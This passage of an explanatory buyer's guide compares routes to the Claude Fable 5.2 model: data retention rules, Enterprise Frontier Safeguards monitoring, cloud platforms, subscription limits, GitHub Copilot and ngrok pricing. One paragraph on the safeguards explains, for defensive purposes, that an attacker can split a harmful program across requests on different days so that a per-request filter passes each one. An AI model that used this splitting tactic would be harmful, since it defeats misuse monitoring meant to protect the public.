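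### How long the data is kept, and where

A policy that took effect on June 9, 2026, the day Fable 5 came out, requires prompts and responses from Fable and Mythos to be stored for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the policy applies on every platform that offers these models. Anthropic calls the models under this policy "covered models", and Microsoft confirms in its announcement that Fable 5.2 is one.

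The policy mainly affected organizations with zero data retention, meaning Anthropic doesn't store their prompts and responses. Anthropic already stored data from its consumer plans for safety purposes, so nothing changed for those users.

Many companies disliked the new rule. TweakTown's *Microsoft legal is evaluating Anthropic's Claude Fable over how it saves prompts* relayed a report that Microsoft's lawyers were reviewing Fable 5 because of it. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, in September Anthropic responded to customers' objections with a different way to monitor their use.

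The choice of cloud affects who holds the stored data, and on Bedrock it is AWS. According to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of an AWS article, customers have to turn on a setting called `aws_review` before they can use Fable 5.1. AWS then retains prompts and outputs in its own systems for human safety review, and the customer doesn't have to share them with Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *AWS adds Claude Fable 5.1 to Bedrock & AWS platform*, reports that AWS can keep the data for up to 30 days and that Amazon staff can review it.

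These accounts describe Fable 5.1. If the same terms apply to Fable 5.2, Bedrock suits a company that already trusts Amazon with its data and doesn't want to trust Anthropic with it too. It wouldn't suit a company that can't let any outside party read its prompts, such as a law firm with strict confidentiality duties, which would need zero retention.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), Anthropic tries to monitor for misuse without holding customers' data. Customers store their prompts and responses in cloud infrastructure they control, and automated safety monitoring runs on them there.

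The monitoring needs stored data because a single request may look harmless. An attacker could ask for parts of a harmful program on different days, and a filter that sees one request at a time might pass them all. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) also mentions criminals who use a company's stolen login credentials. Their activity is hard to spot without a record of normal traffic. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

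Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1 and promised a phased rollout starting later in the fall. On November 23, Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. A day later, Kovacs wrote in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026) that the system was in public beta, and Europa Press reported in *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) that the first customers had it in place.

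EFS is now in public beta, although Microsoft's announcement and Anthropic's product page still describe it as not yet available. Anthropic plans to support EFS on its own platform, Claude Code, Claude Enterprise, both AWS offerings, Google's Agent Platform and Foundry. Some of these may not have it yet, so buyers should check the specific service they use.

In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention and add the monitoring later. According to the AWS article, customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention on both AWS services only for internal use, and only through December 31, 2026. The article predates Fable 5.2, so AWS customers should confirm whether these limits apply to the new model. A company that built a Fable product for its own clients might not qualify.

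Storing the data should cost little. Anthropic's rate card lists 10 kilobytes of text as about 2,500 tokens, so a billion tokens take up roughly 4 gigabytes. Sending them to Fable 5.2 as fresh input costs $8,000. A company will probably spend more on setting up the storage and controlling who can read it than on disk space.

### What a buyer gains and loses

Buying through a cloud provider mainly saves administrative work. A company that already buys from Amazon, Google or Microsoft doesn't need to set up a new supplier, and its developers can often use their existing logins. On Google Cloud's Anthropic-managed service, they use their Google Cloud credentials. According to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026), Claude in Foundry became generally available in late June and works with an existing Azure account and its controls for networking,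 governance and data. On AWS, a customer with a negotiated private offer can accept it during sign-up.

For regulated companies, the location of the data may matter more than convenience. Bedrock keeps data within AWS, and the service Google manages processes data within Google's cloud. A bank that has already approved one of these clouds for confidential records may find it much easier to approve Fable there than to assess Anthropic from scratch. The offerings Anthropic runs appear on the same cloud bill but don't give the bank that advantage.

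Google Cloud also advertises automatic scaling, load balancing and failover, which moves work to other machines when some fail. These are an advantage over running a downloadable model on rented servers, but a weaker reason to choose Google over Anthropic's own API, where customers don't manage servers either.

The main disadvantage is that some features are missing. Claude Managed Agents isn't available on Bedrock or Google's own service, so companies using either one have to run their agent software themselves. Fast mode isn't available on either AWS offering.

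Safety refusals also take more work to handle on most clouds, because only Google Cloud's Anthropic-managed service has the automatic retry on Anthropic's servers. In its announcement, Microsoft says customers will get an answer from Opus when Fable's filters block a query, but it doesn't mention that API customers have to set up this fallback. Developers on Foundry may want to test it before relying on it.

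Bedrock supports the refund for switching models after a refusal, at least for Fable 5.1. The feature there is a test version that covers retries on Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 and doesn't apply to every refusal.

Claude Platform on AWS is the better choice for a company that wants one AWS bill and as many of Anthropic's features as possible. Bedrock is better if Amazon has to hold the data. The decision is similar on Google Cloud, except that both services there have fast mode. Foundry customers don't have this choice for Fable 5.2. Those who need a model that runs on Azure itself would have to use another one, such as Opus 5.5.

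### When Fable 5 went offline

Buying through a cloud doesn't guarantee access to the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after releasing it in June and apologized to customers for the disruption. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos models to government directives. On June 30, Virtualization Review described both as involved in an access dispute with the US government. Neither account explains what the government objected to.

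The exact length of the suspension is also unclear, but it was less than 12 weeks. In Anthropic's list of announcements, the withdrawal and the return both fall between the launches of Fable 5 on June 9 and Fable 5.1 on September 1.

Google's customers also lost access to Fable 5, which a Google Cloud forum post said would be "returning soon". A second cloud account would have been poor protection because the dispute was over the model itself. A government order can apply to every company that offers a model, while an ordinary technical failure may affect only one.

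Other Claude models remained available. Google offered Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 in the same post, and Microsoft made Claude more widely available in Foundry during the dispute. A company that relies on Fable 5.2 can prepare by testing its most important tasks on Opus 5.5 now, and on another developer's model in case a future order covers all of Anthropic's models. It can also save the instructions and settings each replacement needs, since a prompt written for Fable may not work as well on another model.

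## Claude subscriptions, Microsoft Copilot and ngrok

Many people use Fable 5.2 without an API account or a cloud contract. They reach it through a Claude subscription, a Copilot product from Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, or a gateway such as ngrok's, which passes requests to models from many companies. Customers pay for every token on some of these routes and pay a monthly fee that covers part of their use on others.

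### What each Claude plan includes

All paid Claude plans offer Fable 5.2, but only some include it in the subscription fee. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* sets out the rules, which also apply to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In this table, a seat is one person's place on an organization's plan.

| Plan or seat | How the customer pays for Fable |
|---|---|
| Free | No access |
| Pro | Usage credits from the first token |
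| Max and Ultra | Up to 50% of the weekly limit at no extra cost, then usage credits |
| Team, standard seat | Usage credits from the first token |
| Team, premium seat | Up to 50% of the weekly limit at no extra cost, then usage credits |
| Enterprise, standard seat (older contracts) | Usage credits, if the organization has enabled them |
| Enterprise, premium seat (older contracts) | Up to 50% of the weekly limit at no extra cost, then usage credits |
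| Enterprise, usage-based | API rates |

The 50% is a cap within the weekly limit, and other Claude models draw on the same limit. The most a subscriber can spend on Fable in a week is therefore

Fable allowance = the smaller of 50% and (100% − use of other models)

A subscriber who has used 70% of the week's limit on Opus has only 30% left for Fable. Once a subscriber has used 50% of the limit on Fable, they can use the other half on another model or continue using Fable with usage credits.

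Fable models use up the limit faster than other Claude models, but Anthropic doesn't give a rate. Subscribers can estimate it by checking the percentage in their usage settings before and after a typical task. If the task takes 2% of the weekly limit, 25 such tasks will use up the Fable allowance.

To use usage credits after reaching a limit, subscribers on individual plans first have to turn them on in their usage settings or with the `/usage-credits` command in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. On Team and Enterprise plans, a member with billing access turns them on for the whole organization. Other members can use `/usage-credits` to send their administrators a request.

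The split between plans began on July 20, 2026. Before that, a temporary promotion let Pro and standard Team subscribers also spend up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5. Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) reports that availability had changed repeatedly over several days, which Anthropic blamed on unexpectedly high demand. Max subscribers kept Fable, but their bonus usage ended at the same time. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* calculates that this cut their regular limits by 33%, so the half they can spend on Fable shrank by the same proportion.

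Pro and standard Team subscribers received a one-time $100 credit for the change. They could spend it on any Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*. The Decoder expected the credit to run out quickly, and for heavy users it probably did. At Fable 5's prices, $100 paid for four runs of the example agent job from earlier sections. It would pay for nine on Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offered no such credit with the newer models.

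### Who gains from the price cut

Pro and standard Team subscribers pay API prices for Fable, as The Decoder notes, so they get the full 20% reduction. With $20 of usage credits, a Pro subscriber can send Fable 5.2 125 requests of 10,000 input and 2,000 output tokens each, compared with 100 on Fable 5.1. Organizations on usage-based Enterprise plans also save 20% per token.

A Max subscriber who stays within the weekly limit pays the same monthly fee as before. Vonk (2026) writes in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* that the token price changes nothing for people who use Claude through a subscription, and that what counts is how fast they use up their weekly limit. This is true of Max and Ultra subscribers until they reach the Fable cap. The token price does affect Pro subscribers, who buy every Fable token separately, and Max subscribers who continue with usage credits after reaching the cap.

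If Anthropic weights each model's use by its token price, the price cut would still let subscribers do 25% more work within their weekly limit on Fable 5.2 than on Fable 5.1. Anthropic hasn't announced such a change, so subscribers would have to measure it on their own tasks.

Lower prices also make upgrading from Pro to Max just for Fable a little less attractive. A Pro subscriber who spent $100 a month on Fable 5.1 credits would spend $80 for the same tokens on Fable 5.2. Upgrading saves money if the extra monthly fee is less than the cost of the credits it replaces and the Max allowance is large enough for the work.

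### The launch offers

Anthropic gave many subscribers extra Fable usage when it released Fable 5.2. The offers began on November 9 and covered all three Fable models, according to the German version of Anthropic's help page, *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote*.

For one week, Pro subscribers and users with standard Team seats could use Fable as part of their plan for up to 50% of their weekly limit, and they got one Fable limit reset. Digital Matters' *Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives November 16 as the end of that week. These users now pay for Fable with usage credits again.

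Max and Ultra subscribers and people with premium seats received between one and three resets:

| Time since the first paid invoice | Fable limit resets |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 1 |
| 6 to 12 months | 2 |
| More than 12 months | 3 |

A reset gives back the part of the weekly limit that the subscriber has used on Fable. In Anthropic's example, a subscriber has used 80% of the limit, 50% on Fable and 30% on other models. After the reset, the total drops to 30%, and the full Fable allowance is available again. For accounts with a separate five-hour limit, the reset also restores all of that limit, including the part used on other models.

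Resets are most useful late in the week, after heavy use of Fable. A subscriber who has used only 10% of the limit on Fable gets 10% back, and Anthropic doesn't undo resets. Someone with three resets who used the whole 50% before each one could do four times as much Fable work in a week as usual.

The resets expire, and subscribers who cancel or downgrade lose any they haven't used. Leftover resets are now much less useful to Pro subscribers, because their Fable use no longer counts toward the weekly limit. A reset could still refill a five-hour window.

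To qualify, customers needed paid billing in place before 10 a.m. Pacific time on November 9. People in a free trial get their resets when the trial becomes a paid subscription. Anthropic measures from the first paid invoice, so time away from Claude doesn't count against returning customers. For Team and Enterprise seats, it uses the organization's first invoice, so a recent hire at a long-standing customer could receive three resets if they joined before the deadline.

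Anthropic excluded the free plan, standard Enterprise seats, and both self-service and usage-based Enterprise plans from the offers.

### How Enterprise access turns on

On Enterprise plans, Fable 5.2 was off at launch. Administrators could enable it immediately or opt out. If they did neither, Anthropic added it on November 16, seven days after launch, to every role (a group of permissions that a company assigns to some of its staff) that already had a Fable model enabled.

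A company that had never enabled any Fable model therefore still has to enable Fable 5.2 manually. If a company had enabled Fable 5 or 5.1 only for its engineers, the automatic change gave Fable 5.2 only to those engineers.

The change also replaced older Fable models with Fable 5.2 wherever they were set as the default, so staff at those companies may have switched models without choosing to. Their company's bill may have risen despite the lower token prices. Administrators who took no action in November can check by comparing the cost per person before and after November 16.

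On Team plans, an owner controls which models members can use.

### Which Copilot has Fable 5.2

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products, and two November announcements concern different ones. Microsoft's *Available today* (2026), published on November 11, refers to Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer office tasks for Microsoft 365 users, and Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own AI agents. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with its own plans, settings and billing, got the model two days earlier.

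Microsoft began gradually rolling out Fable to eligible users of **Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio** on November 11, though availability may vary by region and organization. Administrators control access in the Microsoft 365 admin center. In both products, Fable can use the organization's files, meetings, chats and business data that the user already has permission to access.

Microsoft announced no price for Fable in these products and no fast mode. Copilot customers may not pay Anthropic's prices of $8 and $40, since Microsoft may charge in other units or include some use in a license. A company should ask Microsoft for the price before moving a large workload to the model.

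Anthropic also has its own product for Microsoft's office software, Claude for Microsoft 365. Using Fable in it falls under the user's Claude plan, so Max subscribers can use their weekly allowance there.

**GitHub Copilot.** GitHub (2026) made Fable 5.2 generally available on November 9 to Copilot customers on the Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans. GitHub's Max plan is separate from Anthropic's plan of the same name. Users can choose the model on GitHub's website, in its apps, on the command line, and in code editors such as Visual Studio Code, the JetBrains programs and Xcode.

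On Business and Enterprise plans, the policy for Fable 5.2 is off by default, so an administrator first has to enable it. By enabling it, the organization acknowledges Anthropic's data retention rule for Fable. Anthropic doesn't train its models on the stored data.

Some enterprises can get an exemption through their GitHub account team, which lets them use Fable with zero data retention until the end of 2026. An administrator still has to enable the policy after GitHub approves the exemption. From January, these customers will need Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to keep using the model.

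GitHub charges for Fable 5.2 by use, at the provider's list price, so the example agent job would cost $11, the same as on Anthropic's API. GitHub reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 solved more tasks than Fable 5.1 with fewer steps and tool calls, but it published no figures for the difference. If Fable 5.2 also needs fewer steps and tool calls on a customer's own tasks, the bill could fall by more than 20%.

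Enterprise administrators on GitHub can limit spending by giving everyone in a cost center, such as a department, the same individual budget for AI use.

GitHub's announcement of Fable 5.2 doesn't include fast mode. GitHub released a fast version of Opus 4.8 as a separate preview, so if it adds a fast version of Fable, that might also be a separate choice.

### What ngrok's gateway does with a request

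The American company ngrok sells tools that connect software over the internet. Its AI Gateway lets developers use models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others through one address and one type of key. ngrok added Fable 5.2 on November 10, the day after the model's release, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 is in AI Gateway* (2026).

A request to Fable goes through these steps:

1. The developer's application sends the request to the gateway with an access key, which identifies the ngrok customer.
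2. The gateway checks that the key allows this model and that the customer has credits left.
3. It removes certain settings that it doesn't support for the model and sends the request to Anthropic with a second key, called a provider key.
4. If the attempt fails, the gateway may try another provider key or the next model on a list the developer has chosen.
5. It returns the answer to the application and records details such as the token counts and the response time.

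Customers can use ngrok's provider key and pay with ngrok credits, or store their own Anthropic key with ngrok and have Anthropic bill them directly. ngrok recommends the second option to customers who have negotiated prices with a provider.

### What ngrok charges

Customers who pay with credits get Anthropic's list prices, because ngrok (2026) passes on provider costs without a markup. The company then adds a processing fee of 5 cents per million tokens, whichever key the customer uses. ngrok bases the fee on all tokens in the request and the response, so the total for a Fable request is

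total = Anthropic's charge + (input tokens + output tokens) × $0.05 ÷ 1,000,000

For a request with 10,000 input and 2,000 output tokens, ngrok's fee adds 0.06 cents to a cost of 16 cents, or about 0.4%. The fee matters more for agents, because it is the same for every token, whatever the token's price. If cached tokens count like any others, the fee adds 25% to Anthropic's price of 20 cents per million tokens for cache reads. The agent job uses 10.6 million tokens, nearly all of them cache reads, so the fee would be 53 cents and the total $11.53.

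The fee also raises the cost of small models by a larger percentage. On Haiku 5.5, where a million input tokens cost 10 cents at the lower rate, it raises the price of input by half.

Customers buy credits in advance. The minimum purchase is $5, and the balance can't exceed $500, which is enough for 43 of the agent jobs. Customers can set the balance to refill automatically from a saved card, with an optional limit on spending in each billing period. Credits expire after 365 days, according to ngrok.

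When the balance reaches zero, the gateway rejects new requests, even from customers who use their own Anthropic key, because they still pay the processing fee. For them, the minimum purchase of $5 covers the fee on 100 million tokens, or about nine of the agent jobs.

Customers with their own key should also check which key the gateway used. If Anthropic rejects a request because the customer has reached a rate limit, the gateway can retry it with ngrok's key. The customer would then pay for the model in credits at list price, without their own discount. With a 10% discount, the agent job costs $10.43 on the customer's key, fee included, and $11.53 on ngrok's.

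### Settings that change or fail at the gateway

The gateway doesn't offer fast mode for Fable 5.2. If an application requests it, ngrok removes the setting and runs the request at standard speed and price. The request succeeds, so a developer might not notice the slower speed, but the `Ngrok-AIG-Removed-Params` response header lists every setting the gateway removed.

Developers can send requests in Anthropic's format or in OpenAI's older chat completions format, but the gateway removes the effort setting from chat completions requests for all Claude models. An application that uses that format can't turn Fable down to low or medium effort for simple questions, so the model would presumably run at high, Anthropic's default. Adding an instruction to answer without deliberating is a poor substitute, because in Anthropic's testing it didn't stop the model from thinking when effort was set to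 medium or above.

Developers who move from Fable 5.1 may also run into errors, because Fable 5.2 rejects four kinds of request that the older model accepted, including those that force the model to use a tool and those that explicitly turn thinking on or off. The gateway passes these errors back and doesn't try the next model on the list.

In ngrok, a virtual model is a name, such as "chat-default", that stands for an ordered list of up to ten models. An administrator can move every application that uses the name to Fable 5.2 by putting that model at the top of the list, without changing the applications' code. Any application that sends a request only Fable 5.1 accepts will then stop working, so it makes sense to test each one before the switch.

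Very long answers can exceed ngrok's default time limit of 15 minutes for each attempt. At 98 tokens per second, Fable would generate about 88,000 tokens in that time, below its maximum of 128,000. Developers can raise the limit or stream the answer, so that the text arrives as the model writes it. For streamed answers, the limit applies only until the first data arrives. After that, the connection fails only if Anthropic sends nothing for 30 seconds, though developers still pay for a stream that fails partway.

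The gateway doesn't store the text of requests and answers unless the customer turns on a capture feature, which keeps it for 30 days. The text still goes to Anthropic, which has its own retention rules.

### The routes compared

| Route | Who bills for Fable | Unit | Main limits | Fast mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Max, Ultra and premium seats | Anthropic | Share of the weekly limit, then usage credits | 50% of the weekly limit before credits | In Claude Code, with usage credits |
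| Claude Pro and standard seats | Anthropic | Usage credits | Available credits | In Claude Code, with usage credits |
| Usage-based Claude Enterprise | Anthropic | Tokens at API rates | Models that administrators enable | In Claude Code, if an owner enables it |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub | Tokens at list price | Eligible plans, administrator policy and budgets | None announced |
| Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio | Microsoft | Not announced | Administrator settings, region | None announced |
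| ngrok with credits | ngrok | Tokens at list price, plus the fee | $500 balance | No |
| ngrok with the customer's Anthropic key | Anthropic, with the fee going to ngrok | Tokens at the customer's Anthropic rates, plus the fee | Anthropic's rate limits and a positive ngrok balance | No |

Prices differ little among the routes with a known price per token. The agent job costs $11 with usage credits or in GitHub Copilot and $11.53 with ngrok credits. Someone with unused Fable allowance on a Max plan can run it in Claude Code at no extra cost if it fits within the weekly limit. For everyone else, the choice depends more on where they already work than on price. GitHub Copilot suits a team that manages its code and budgets on GitHub, and ngrok suits developers who often switch between different companies' models and don't need fast mode.
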